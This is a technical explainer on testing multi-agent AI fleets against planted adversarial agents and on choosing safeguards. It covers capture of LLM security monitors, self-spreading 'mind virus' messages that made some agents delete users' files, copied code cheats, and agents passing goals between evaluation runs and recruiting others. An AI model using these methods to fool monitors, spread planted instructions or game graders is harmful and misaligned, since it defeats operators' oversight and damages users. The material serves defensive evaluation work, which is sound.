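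| | Lying scout | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | One listener | Four agents, by vote |
| Sources | Four scripted scouts, one of which lies | The other members of the group |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 85% right | About 85% right |
| Other models | Down to 62% for the Sonnet models | 17–36% right |
| One agent with all the facts | Not tested | Nearly 100% right |

Most models did worse in the hidden-fact task than a group would have done by tossing a single coin. They could solve the problem when one agent had all the facts, so the groups must have failed to share the facts or to act on them. Human groups often fail in the same way. They discuss what everyone already knows, and members don't mention the facts that only they have, or stop pressing them once the group seems to agree.

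More scepticism helps in the scout task because a report that conflicts with the others is probably a lie. In the hidden-fact task, the same scepticism would lead an agent to dismiss the report it needs most, since nobody else can confirm it. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that a decisive fact in favour of B exists, and a colleague then reports one. If the agent believes there is a 5% chance that the colleague would report such a fact when none exists, it should be 83% confident that the fact is real. If it puts that chance at 50%, it should be only 33% confident, and it will probably stay with the majority.

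Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less sceptical in general would fix one problem but worsen the other. This follows from the design of the tasks, but Anthropic did not report an experiment that varied scepticism directly. The votes also don't show how many failures came from listeners who rejected a fact and how many from members who never mentioned it. More scepticism would do harm in the first case but matter little in the second. Mythos 5 did best on both tasks, so models can improve on one without getting worse at the other.

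To do well on both, an agent has to decide separately how much to trust each source. The listener could do this by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports, but no such comparison is possible for a fact that only one member knows. Human institutions help with the same problem. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with a stake in the outcome but still hear a lone witness. Anthropic points out that AI agents have no equivalent institutions yet, so a fleet's designers have to supply the checks.

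## Testing a fleet with planted agents

An evaluator can use a population's response curve to predict what planted agents can achieve, then test the prediction directly by planting some. Magistrali and Shani's August 2026 study of twelve security monitors gives an order to follow. The evaluator tests the agents alone, runs the population without adversaries, fits its response curve and records a forecast. Only after that, the evaluator adds planted agents, trying several different numbers of them, and finally removes them.

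### Agents alone and agents together

The monitors judged an alert about a data transfer that followed a change of permissions. Magistrali and Shani wrote six versions of the alert, ordered by how well legitimate activity explained the transfer, and first asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge each one with no partner and no history. The model dismissed the version with the weakest legitimate explanation 1% of the time and the version with the strongest 89% of the time.

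Two versions in the middle differ only in whether a minor log line is missing or has arrived late and matches the records. When tested alone, the model dismissed the missing-line alert 39% of the time and the late-line alert 34%. In groups of twelve with no planted agents, it dismissed the missing-line alert about 26% of the time and the late-line alert about 54%. The order reversed and the gap grew to about 28 percentage points, so an evaluator who tested only isolated agents would have ranked the two alerts wrongly.

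Testing agents in pairs may not help either. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured how far five models moved towards one neighbour's opinion, then ran discussions among six agents. DeepSeek moved furthest but its groups stayed divided, while Claude moved least and its groups converged. Yang could predict which groups would converge by measuring how agents responded to a whole group's written arguments. The calibration therefore has to use the kind of interaction the fleet will have.

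In Magistrali and Shani's populations, each round had twelve meetings between random pairs, so an agent made two decisions per round on average. Neither agent saw the other's current choice. Afterwards, each stored both choices and the partner's job title in a memory that held its last five meetings. Influence could spread only through this memory. The first fifteen rounds had no planted agents.

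From these rounds, Magistrali and Shani took every decision by an agent with a full memory, grouped the decisions by the number *d* of partners' dismissals in that memory, and averaged the probability of dismissing. The result is the response curve *g*(*d*). For the missing-line alert it looks like this:

| Dismissals among five remembered choices | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
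| Probability of dismissing | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The last value comes from only 11 decisions, because agents in a peaceful population rarely meet five dismissals in a row. Forecasts from adversary-free logs have this basic weakness because an attack moves agents to a part of the curve that ordinary operation hardly covers. An evaluator could collect more data on that part by starting some adversary-free runs with memories full of dismissals.

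### A forecast by hand

Suppose that *k* of *N* agents are planted and always dismiss, while honest agents dismiss with probability *m*. The share of dismissals that agents see is then

*φ* = ((*N* − *k*)*m* + *k*) / *N*

If the five remembered choices are independent draws, the number of dismissals among them follows a binomial distribution. Averaging the response curve over that distribution gives the honest agents' next dismissal rate:

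*F*(*m*) = Σ<sub>d</sub> C(5, *d*) *φ*<sup>d</sup> (1 − *φ*)<sup>5−d</sup> *g*(*d*)

The sum runs from *d* = 0 to 5, and C(5, *d*) is the number of ways to place *d* dismissals in five slots. The forecast is the rate *m* for which *F*(*m*) = *m*.

If the response curve is a straight line, the sum reduces to the height of that line at *φ*, and one can solve the equation by hand. On the late-line alert, the population without planted agents settles at 0.537, where *F* has a slope of 0.466. The line through that point is 0.287 + 0.466*φ*. With four planted agents among twelve, *φ* is (8*m* + 4)/12, or 0.667*m* + 0.333, so

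*m* = 0.287 + 0.466(0.667*m* + 0.333) = 0.442 + 0.311*m*

and *m* = 0.442/0.689, or about 0.64. The rise from 0.54 has two parts. Seeing the planted agents' dismissals adds about 7 percentage points, and honest agents copying one another's extra dismissals adds about 3.

The table sets this straight line beside the forecasts that Magistrali and Shani recorded from the full curve.

| Planted agents among twelve | Straight line | Recorded forecast | Measured |
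|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.596 | 0.599 | 0.606 |
| 4 | 0.641 | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| 5 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

Every recorded forecast was within 0.008 of the result. Magistrali and Shani had counted anything within 0.05 as a success, which is a weak test, since guessing 0.65 every time would also have passed. Estimates interpolated from attacks with one, three and six planted agents are a better comparison. Those estimates had an average error of 0.016 to 0.021, compared with 0.006 for the forecasts, which used no data from attacks. However, Magistrali and Shani had seen the results of those attacks when they chose the type of model.

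The errors were also small partly because two mistakes mostly cancelled out. Honest agents responded more strongly to a given number of dismissals than the curve predicted, but the mix of dismissals in their memories had less effect on them than the binomial formula assumed. With four planted agents, the first mistake contributed about +0.022 to the error and the second about −0.017.

The same curve predicted the behaviour of larger populations less exactly.

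| Agents | Planted | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | 0.658 | 0.633 |
| 24 | 12 | 0.710 | 0.681 |
| 48 | 16 | 0.656 | 0.626 |
| 48 | 24 | 0.707 | 0.674 |

All four forecasts were too high, by up to 0.033. Population size probably didn't cause the error, because new runs with twelve agents, four of them planted, also came out 0.030 below the forecast. These later runs used different hardware and software from the runs used to fit the curve, but refitting it on logs from the new system removed only about a quarter of the error.

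In this design, the forecast depends almost entirely on the planted agents' share of the fleet, because each agent remembers five meetings regardless of fleet size. That may not hold for agents that see more peers as the fleet grows. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction can strengthen or reverse the biases of individual models, and that these effects change nonlinearly with group size.

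### What to plant and where

The influence of planted agents depends on what they say as well as how many there are. On the missing-line alert, Magistrali and Shani's planted agents gained their 21 percentage points by giving expert-sounding reasons. Silent agents with the same senior job title gained only 7 points, though that result comes from just four runs.

Arguments also had some effect when a written rule settled the case. In another test, a policy said that nobody could dismiss an alert if a required record was missing. Honest agents broke this rule in 1.1% of decisions. Adding six silent planted agents did not change that rate, but adding six that argued raised it to 4.9%. The forecast of about 1% was still within the tolerance of 0.05, which was far too loose for a task where mistakes are rare but serious.

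Scripted material may be less persuasive than material from real agents. When Vaid planted accepted cheats in a shared record of code, agents copied cheats written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but those written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. An evaluator who writes the planted text by hand could therefore overestimate a fleet's safety.

The visibility of planted agents can matter more than how many there are. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) put one planted agent into a simulated discussion among fifty others. The share of the others that ended up on its side was 10.4% when none of them could see its posts and 42.9% when all of them could.

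Magistrali and Shani let any agent meet any other, but in many fleets a few agents deal with most of the others. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* measured how this affects the tipping share, using simulated agents that followed decision rules extracted from four language models. On the network with the most unequal connections, the median tipping share was 3% when the planted agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they held the least connected ones. A test with random placement would therefore have overestimated the smallest share an attacker needed by a factor of about five. The evaluator should map which agents communicate with each other and include runs with planted agents in the best-connected positions.

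### After the planted agents leave

Once the planted agents have gone, the population returns to its old behaviour if that is the only stable state. As with majority copying, a second stable state can exist only if the response has a slope above one somewhere. Magistrali and Shani calculated a ceiling on the slope of *F*, which is five times the largest step between neighbouring values of *g*. For the missing-line alert, the largest step is from 0.490 to 0.661, so the ceiling is about 0.86. For the late-line alert, the ceiling is 0.904. Because both ceilings are below one, two populations that start at different dismissal rates for the same alert move closer together with each update, and the model predicts that they end up at the same rate.

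On the late-line alert, Magistrali and Shani ran six planted agents for either five or thirty rounds, then replaced them with new honest agents. Thirty rounds later, the monitors' average dismissal rate was 0.529 after the short attack and 0.531 after the long one, both close to the forecast of 0.537.

In the opinion experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, the populations that stayed captured had steeper curves. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the models that conformed less, and it did not lock in on the gender dispute that trapped Gemma 3 27B. We would therefore expect monitors running on Llama 3.1 8B to recover, as they did, but a fleet running on a model that follows majorities more closely might not.

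Even for Llama, Magistrali and Shani could not rule out a ceiling above one. When they refitted the curve to random resamples of their runs, the 95% interval for the ceiling was 0.783 to 1.021. The ceiling depends on memories with five dismissals, the least common type, for which they had 185 decisions. But a ceiling above one would not prove that a second stable state exists. The steepest slope without planted agents was only 0.61, with an interval of 0.57 to 0.67, over the range of dismissal rates that the fitted curve can produce. Recalculating the curve for a lower temperature, which makes a model's choices more predictable, pushed the ceiling above one, but no experiment has tested populations at that setting.

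How the planted agents leave may also matter. In a further test on the same alert, Magistrali and Shani waited until a population was captured, which they defined as at least three quarters of the honest agents dismissing the alert for three rounds in a row. They then dealt with the six planted agents in one of three ways, with four runs for each.

| Treatment of planted agents | Runs that ended near their own starting rate | Runs captured again later | Rounds observed |
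|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by new honest agents | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 55 |
| Made honest, with memories from the attack | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 60 |
| Removed, leaving six agents | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 90 |

All twelve runs left the captured state within nine rounds. Four met the definition of capture again between rounds 48 and 56, without any planted agents. This may be chance, because a group of six needs only five dismissals to count as captured. When Magistrali and Shani repeated the replacement test with eight runs, the average across runs was again close to the forecast, but only four runs ended near their starting rate, so an average can hide incomplete recovery in individual fleets.

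He, Shen and colleagues found that longer attacks had a larger effect after the planted agents were removed. They planted 80 agents among 200 and removed them after ten or thirty rounds. At round fifty, when both simulations stopped, support for the planted position was 1 percentage point above normal after the short attack and 5.5 points above it after the long one. But the population had forty rounds to recover from the short attack and only twenty from the long one. Magistrali and Shani avoided this problem by allowing thirty rounds of recovery in both cases.

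Their monitors also forget quickly, because five memory slots turn over in about two and a half rounds at two meetings per round. But *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes agents that wrote planted ideas into files, where the ideas survived context resets. A recovery test for a fleet with files or shared memory has to leave those stores in place and run long enough for agents to read from them again.

### Letting agents see one another's reasons

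Visible reasons cancelled the planted agents' average gain on the missing-line alert, but the underlying levels are less encouraging.

| Honest agents' reasons | Before the attack | During the attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 26% | 47% | +21 points |
| Visible | 43% | 41% | −2 points |

Showing the monitors reasons made them far more willing to dismiss the alert even before any planted agent arrived. During the attack, they dismissed it only slightly less often than monitors that could not see reasons. A safeguard can therefore seem to remove an attacker's influence when it has mostly moved the population towards the attacker's goal before the attack.

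Magistrali and Shani then ran a stricter test on the late-line alert. After fifteen peaceful rounds, they copied each population and ran it for sixty more rounds, once with six planted agents and once without. In one condition, random words of about the same length replaced the honest agents' reasons. Each condition had six pairs of runs.

| Honest agents' reasons | Dismissals without attack | Dismissals with attack | Increase | Attacked runs captured |
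|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 56% | 70% | 14 points | 6 of 6 |
| Real | 62% | 65% | 3 points | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37% | 51% | 14 points | 1 of 6 |

The attack again added less when populations saw real reasons. But these populations started closer to the threshold and reached capture an average of 39 rounds earlier than those that saw random words. Magistrali and Shani had predicted the opposite. Five of the six populations with real reasons also met the definition of capture without an attack. In a separate comparison of eight runs per condition, capture came later with visible reasons than with hidden ones, so the effect of reasons on timing is unsettled.

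Faulty reasoning can also persuade agents. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that agents adopted a peer's answer 64% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 87% of the time when they also saw faulty reasoning specific to the question. Showing agents each other's reasoning gives an advantage to the most persuasive agent, so an evaluator should measure its effect using planted agents that argue for their answers as well as state them.

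### How a test can mislead

The monitors' instructions awarded 100 points for matching a partner and deducted 50 for differing, so the monitors conformed partly because they were following instructions. A fleet whose prompt doesn't reward agreement may respond less to planted agents, so the evaluator should not add a scoring rule like this to the production prompt.

The order in which the prompt lists the answers can change the result. When tested alone, Llama was more likely to dismiss the missing-line alert than the late-line one, but this difference almost vanished when the prompt listed dismissal first. Gemma 3 4B was much more sensitive, since swapping the order moved its probability of dismissing the missing-line alert from 0 to 1. Magistrali and Shani tested both orders on isolated agents but always listed the safe answer first in their populations, so their forecasts apply to that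 order.

Some tasks can't show how much a model copies its peers, because the model's answer to each case hardly varies. Two Qwen 2.5 models almost never dismissed the two least explained alerts and almost always dismissed the other four. Phi-4's answers were nearly as fixed. Because these models didn't waver on any alert, Magistrali and Shani could not fit a useful curve or test a forecast for them, so all the population results come from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. An evaluator might mistake such steady answers for resistance to peers, even though the same model could copy strongly on a harder case.

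Average behaviour and capture can also lead to opposite conclusions. In one set of eight runs with six planted agents, honest agents dismissed the late-line alert 69% of the time on average, below the 75% threshold, but all eight runs met the definition of capture within sixty rounds. A control set without planted agents averaged 53%, and three of its eight runs also met the definition. Because dismissals fluctuate, they are more likely to cross any given threshold in a longer test. The evaluator should report both measures and compare each attack with an equally long run without planted agents.

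A small number of runs can easily miss rare failures. If a fleet gets through four attack runs without capture, its true capture rate could still be as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After eight runs without capture, the limit is 31%, and getting it below 5% takes 59. Small fleets need the most runs because their agents' memories are strongly correlated, as Flint and colleagues explain.

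### Reading a pass

A fleet can be unsafe even when the forecast is accurate. Magistrali and Shani's forecast for six planted agents was within 0.03 of the measured average across eight runs, and all eight ended in capture. An evaluator can use the forecast to predict the danger but still has to decide how large a shift the fleet's operator can accept.

If the planted agents barely change a fleet's behaviour, no run ends in capture, and behaviour returns to normal afterwards, the evaluator has good evidence that the fleet can withstand agents that keep repeating one message. That evidence is limited to the tested task, model, prompt, memory and network. It also doesn't cover an exploiter that adapts to the fleet's responses, since Magistrali and Shani's planted agents followed a fixed script.

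A fleet can also pass because its agents ignore everyone. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found that instructing models to resist peers who were wrong also made them reject peers who were right. The evaluator can check for this by adding runs in which the planted agents promote the correct answer and the honest agents start with the wrong one. If the honest agents keep their starting answers in both kinds of run, they are safe from planted agents but gain nothing from their peers.

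## Choosing copying rules and safeguards

A safeguard can change which outputs reach an agent, how the agent responds to them, or which agents can observe which others. Each stops only some exploits, and most have drawbacks even when nobody attacks. The right choice therefore depends on the copying rule the evaluator has measured.

### Checking work before agents copy it

A check removes bad work before it reaches the page, library or training set that others learn from. It is the most direct defence against false scores and harmful methods, and it can also keep a planted minority below the share needed to tip the population.

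Suppose planted agents supply 20% of the output a fleet sees, and each honest agent copies the majority of three randomly chosen demonstrators. Under this rule, the planted behavior takes over if the planted share exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. A check that catches 60% of planted output and never rejects honest work would let through 8 planted and 80 honest items out of every 100. The planted share would fall to 8/88, or about 9%, which is too low for the planted behavior to take over. The table shows how this changes if the check is less accurate.

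| Planted work caught | Honest work wrongly rejected | Planted share of what passes | Honest agents still using the original option in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 9.1% | 95% |
| 60% | 10% | 10.0% | 93% |
| 60% | 25% | 11.8% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 13.0% | 0% |

False alarms help the exploiter because they remove honest work that would have outvoted the planted work. If the check catches a share *c* of planted work and wrongly rejects a share *a* of honest work, a fleet with planted share *f* and majority copying of strength *D* holds only if

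*f*(1 − *c*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *a*)) < *D*/8

With 20% planted and *D* = 1, a check works only if planted work passes less than half as often as honest work. At *D* = 0.5, the tipping share is about 6%, so even the check in the first row would fail. The same check does little for proportional copiers, raising the honest form's final share from 17% to 26% with floors of 0.045.

An exploiter can get more planted work past the check by resubmitting rejected items. If each rejected item gets one more try, with the same 60% chance of being caught, 64% of the planted work gets through. It then makes up 14% of what agents see, which pushes the fleet past its tipping point. A designer should limit retries, or at least count them.

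These figures assume that the check catches only the planted agents' own output, perhaps by its source, and passes honest agents' copies of it. A check on the behaviour itself, such as a test that rejects bad code no matter who wrote it, protects much better. If it catches 60% of all uses of the planted option, the fleet can withstand up to 43% planted agents instead of 24%. It also makes takeovers easier to undo. Once the planted agents leave, the original option recovers if more than about 7% of honest agents still use it. Without a check, half of them would have to be using it.

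Checks can also be corrupted. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) includes an attack that biases the checker towards accepting unsupported claims. A corrupted check could do more harm than no check if agents see its verdicts and take acceptance as permission. Vaid traced the higher rate of cheating in teams to one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Anderson argues that adding another language model as a grader won't remove bad behaviour that earns high rewards, because training then pushes agents to hide it better. He recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents they watch.

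### Combining majority and payoff information

Agents can also use one kind of information to make up for the weaknesses of another, as people did in the farming experiment. Hong, in *Combining Conformist and Payoff Bias in Cultural Evolution*, models learners who weigh payoffs and the majority at once. A learner sees *n* demonstrators, of whom *n*<sub>1</sub> use option 1, and the payoffs *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub> of the two options. If it sees both options in use, it adopts option 1 with probability

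[(*n*<sub>1</sub> ± *D*)*w*<sub>n</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>b</sub>] / [*n* *w*<sub>n</sub> + (*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>)*w*<sub>b</sub>]

The weights *w*<sub>n</sub> and *w*<sub>b</sub> set how much the learner relies on numbers and on payoffs. *D* is added if option 1 is in the majority and subtracted if it is in the minority. A learner that sees only one option adopts it.

With three demonstrators, equal weights of 1, and payoffs of 1.5 for the better option and 1 for the worse, the outcome depends on *D*. If *D* is below 1/6, both options survive, because learners still adopt the worse one fairly often when they see it. Between 1/6 and 2/3, the better option takes over however rare it is at first. Above 2/3, the worse option can survive if it is common enough. At *D* = 1, the worse option takes over if it starts with more than 71% of the population.

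This agrees with Hong's conclusion that moderate majority copying works best. Payoffs help a rare improvement spread until most agents use it, and majority copying then spreads it to the rest. Hong also let *D* and *w*<sub>n</sub> evolve in simulations of 1,000 agents with twenty traits each, where a new rival to one of the traits appeared every ten generations. On average, *D* settled at a modest positive value. In an earlier model by Henrich and Boyd, natural selection favoured the strongest possible conformity, but learners in that model could compare payoffs for themselves, whereas Hong's learners know only the payoffs of options they see others use.

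The combined rule reduces the effect of a false score but does not eliminate it. In the example, suppose a faulty grader inflates the payoff of the worse option for everyone who uses it. At *D* = 0.5, the option spreads from a few users once its displayed payoff exceeds 1.5. At *D* = 1, the displayed payoff must exceed 2.25. A real improvement must also pass this higher threshold, because the rule treats true and false payoffs alike. Hong notes that payoff information also fails when people have the wrong idea of what works, as with rituals for making rain. An agent gains little from combining payoffs with a head count if the payoffs are unreliable.

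### Keeping some agents that do not copy

An honest agent that tests the options itself and never copies influences copiers as much as a planted agent does, but towards the right option. Under the three-demonstrator majority rule, planted agents that make up 12% of the population eventually win over every honest agent. If another 5% of the population tests the options itself, about 85% of the copiers keep the original option.

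Against a larger attack, this safeguard requires more non-copiers. If 20% of agents are planted, another 20% must be non-copiers to keep even half of the copiers on the original option, and 30% to keep about three quarters. Recovery requires fewer. If more than one agent in nine does not copy, copiers return to the original option after the planted agents leave, even if every copier had switched.

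The non-copiers have to repeat others' work, and they help only when they can find the right answer. Testing cannot determine which file format a fleet should use, so the non-copiers would defend the old convention even when a change would be useful. An exploiter can also drown them out by posting more often.

### Limiting who sees whom

An agent with few contacts can influence few others directly. Fewer links also slow the spread of good methods, but they don't always reduce what the group achieves. Czaplicka, Baumann and Rahwan (2024), in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, simulated 100 agents that built new traits on top of earlier ones. Each agent copied its most successful neighbour when it could and otherwise tried to innovate. Copying used 5 units of a fixed budget and an attempt to innovate used 10.

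With more neighbours, the agents reached more complex traits but discovered fewer different ones. In dense networks, they copied the same early successes and stopped exploring alternatives. The average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of neighbours, so a designer may be able to remove some links from a dense fleet without reducing its performance.

A shared search tool can undo this protection. Czaplicka and colleagues added an algorithm that recommended the best next trait found anywhere in the population. Payoffs were highest in very sparse networks where agents used the algorithm about 70% of the time. The algorithm had access to every trait's true payoff. In a fleet where an exploiter could give such an algorithm a false payoff, the planted trait would reach agents with no link to the exploiter. Limiting links also fails if the exploiter gains control of a well-connected agent.

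### Hiding counts and early entries

Early choices have less influence if agents can't see them until enough others have chosen. In the earlier example of agents choosing between two tools in sequence, the group settles on the worse tool 31% of the time, and an exploiter who controls the first two turns always succeeds.

Suppose the designer instead hides the first 21 choices, then reveals which tool most agents chose, and later agents follow that result. The majority is wrong 17% of the time. If an exploiter plants two of the 21 agents, this rises to 33%, so hiding the choices cuts the exploiter's chance of success from certainty to a third.

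The first 21 agents have to run their own tests and can't learn from one another. The method also fails if an exploiter can easily create accounts, because eleven accounts are enough to decide the result. To apply the same idea to prestige copying, the designer hides download or follower counts until someone has tested the work's quality. The designer has to hide the ranking too, since an agent can infer popularity from an entry's position in a sorted list.

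### Mixing language models

Agents that run on the same model tend to fail in the same circumstances. Anderson warns that a misleading feature of a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, could affect every instance at once. Using several models makes this less likely and also weakens subliminal learning.

Mixing models protects a fleet only if they have different weaknesses, and capability is a poor guide to whether they do. In one experiment described below, GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to planted messages as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. A mixed fleet also needs more testing, because the evaluator has to measure a response curve for each model. One model may still dominate, as the stronger one did in the mixed-group naming games.

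### Discarding extreme values

When agents have to agree on a number, such as a price or a risk score, they can limit the influence of planted agents without knowing which agents are planted. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a method for doing this in networks of sensors and robots. Each agent assumes that at most *F* of its neighbours are planted, and in every round it follows three steps:

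1. It sorts its neighbours' values.
2. It discards the *F* largest of the values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. It averages its own value with those that remain.

Suppose *F* is 1, and an agent whose estimate is 10 hears 9, 11 and 12 from honest neighbours and 100 from a planted one. It discards 9 and 100 and moves to 11, the average of 10, 11 and 12. A plain average of all five values would have been 28.4. Without the planted neighbour, the agent would have discarded 9 and 12 and moved to 10.5. The lie therefore has some effect, but no more than if the planted agent had said 12.

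Under this rule, honest agents never leave the range of their own starting values. Whether they also agree depends on the network. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of its members, at least one group contains a member with at least *r* neighbours outside that group. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that honest agents will agree if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than *F* planted neighbours.

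Agents can have many links and still fail to agree. LeBlanc and colleagues describe two groups of four, in which each member is linked to everyone in its own group and to two members of the other. Suppose *F* = 2 and all members of a group start at the same value, but the two groups start at different values. Each agent then discards both outside values as extreme, so the groups never agree, even though no agent is planted. This safeguard therefore conflicts with limiting who sees whom, because it needs enough links between groups for some outside values to be kept.

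The method also does little against lies that stay within the normal range. In a simulated network of fourteen agents whose values started between 0 and 1, the best-connected agent was planted. The method stopped it from pushing the others outside that range, but LeBlanc and colleagues note that it could still steer them to any value within the range by never changing its own. This may not matter if every score from 0 to 1 is safe, but if 0.9 means "release the software" and 0.1 means "stop", the exploiter can choose which happens.

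When accounts are easy to open, an exploiter can defeat the method more simply by opening several. If the exploiter in the earlier example opens a second account that also reports 100, the agent discards only one of the two reports and moves to 33.25. The designer has to set *F* based on how many accounts an exploiter could control, which requires some limit on opening accounts.

Small language models benefit from the same kind of filter. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked fifteen honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. The honest agents all agreed in 60% of trials without planted agents and in 20% of trials with four planted agents. When a filter removed the six highest and six lowest proposals, they agreed in every trial, even though this setting overestimated the number of planted agents. Each figure comes from only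 ten trials. The planted agents did not know about the filter and pushed towards the extremes. Anand and Pappas say that planted agents could evade the filter by proposing values within the honest agents' range.

The filter helped even without planted agents. This fits the earlier finding in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) that groups of language-model agents often failed to agree even when all were honest, mostly because they stalled or ran out of time. Both experiments measured agreement on a number with no right answer, so they don't show that filtered agents make better decisions.

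Written answers have no natural order, so agents can't sort them by size. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which each agent scored its neighbours' answers itself, discarded up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers that it rated below its own, and revised its answer using the rest. The paper compared this with an earlier method that relied on the confidence each sender reported. Each group had four stronger agents, two weaker ones and one planted agent that always claimed complete confidence. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could see all the others.

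| Questions | Who rates an answer | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Its sender | 53% | 42% |
| Mathematics | Each receiver | 54% | 54% |
| Common sense | Its sender | 69% | 14% |
| Common sense | Each receiver | 70% | 70% |

Having agents rate the answers they received prevented the collapse, but the agents gained almost nothing from talking to one another. In mathematics, the weaker agents improved from 26% to 34%, while the stronger ones fell from 81% to 78%. The method also needs two extra model calls per agent in each round, so seven agents and three rounds take 49 calls instead of 7. It fails when the receiver rates a wrong answer above its own.

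### Whether spread can be contained

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Mind Viruses*, in which Papadopoulos and colleagues created messages that persuade agents to adopt an idea and pass it on. A language model repeatedly rewrote the messages, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. They tested some in teams of six coding agents and others in chains of paired agents that exchanged messages, then kept their files but not their conversation.

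In the chains, the most effective messages spread steadily from one agent to the next, largely because they included an instruction to copy them word for word. Some also made agents delete a user's files or install an unknown program. But a paragraph in each agent's standing instructions that warned of "patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves" stopped the spread almost completely. The warning still worked when the researchers developed new messages to overcome it. Warned agents often persuaded infected partners to remove the planted text from their files.

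Other conditions also reduced the spread. In the coding teams, harmful ideas spread less than harmless ones, and most messages failed to get past a single intermediary. In the chains, an infected agent passed the message on in 55% of meetings if it had saved the message in a file that the system loads into its instructions, and in 17% if it had saved the message elsewhere. Preventing agents from editing that file would therefore be a simple safeguard.

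Papadopoulos and colleagues estimate that a message keeps spreading if each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the chance of infection per meeting. If *p* is 55%, two meetings are enough. If four fifths of the fleet ran on an immune model, *p* would fall to 11%, and each infected agent would need to meet at least ten others.

Outside the laboratory, the researchers found several attempts at spreading on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but none was very successful. Anderson says the risk is currently easy to mitigate.

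Planted behaviour is harder to remove once it is common. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that most infected agents would have to be reset at once, or the remaining ones would reinfect the others. If the number of infected agents doubles each round, resetting 90% of them delays the spread by only a little over three rounds. Defences that act during an attack also don't stop it completely. In tests of *INFA-Guard* (2026), a defence against malicious content spreading between agents, attacks on groups of twenty agents had a success rate after three rounds of 20.9% without the defence and 9.1% with it. In groups of fifty, the rates were 17.3% and 9.2%.

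The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 shows that behaviour can persist without anyone planting it. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents passed information and goals from one evaluation run to the next through their message board. One later agent reasoned that it should use the board to recruit others and assign them tasks.

These findings are compatible because the two kinds of content spread for different reasons. The laboratory messages spread only if they persuaded agents to do something unrelated to their work, and a warned agent could recognise the attempt. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and methods that helped them with the task they were already doing. A warning about self-spreading ideas gives an agent little reason to reject something useful. A designer should use such warnings, since they are easy to add, but should not expect them to stop a shortcut that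 earns a high score. The designer should also test whether warned agents still accept good advice, because general scepticism makes agents reject true reports too.

### Matching the safeguard to the rule

The table gives a starting point for each copying rule. It lists warning signs that an operator can look for in ordinary logs, and the first safeguard is the one that most directly counters the easiest exploit.

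| Copying rule | Cheapest exploit | Warning sign | First safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional copying | Write first on new pages, then keep adding text | One source fills a growing share of what agents read | Limit how much of the visible text any source can supply |
| Majority copying | Add enough visible supporters to pass the tipping share | Support for an established option slips slowly while a few sources keep promoting a rival | Check the behaviour itself before others see it, or keep more than one agent in nine from copying if no check exists |
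| Success copying | Find a flaw in the grader and demonstrate it once | A top method scores much worse on new tasks | Rerun top methods on hidden tasks before showing their scores |
| Prestige copying | Buy or fake followers early | Attention grows before anyone has tested the work | Hide counts until an independent test is complete |
| Majority and payoff combined | Inflate the score of an option that already has some users | Popularity and scores rise together, but reruns don't confirm the scores | Verify scores, and keep majority copying moderate |
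| Copying with a check | Offer work that passes the check but does harm it doesn't measure | Later audits find faults in accepted work | Add a second check that tests for different faults and runs on another model family |
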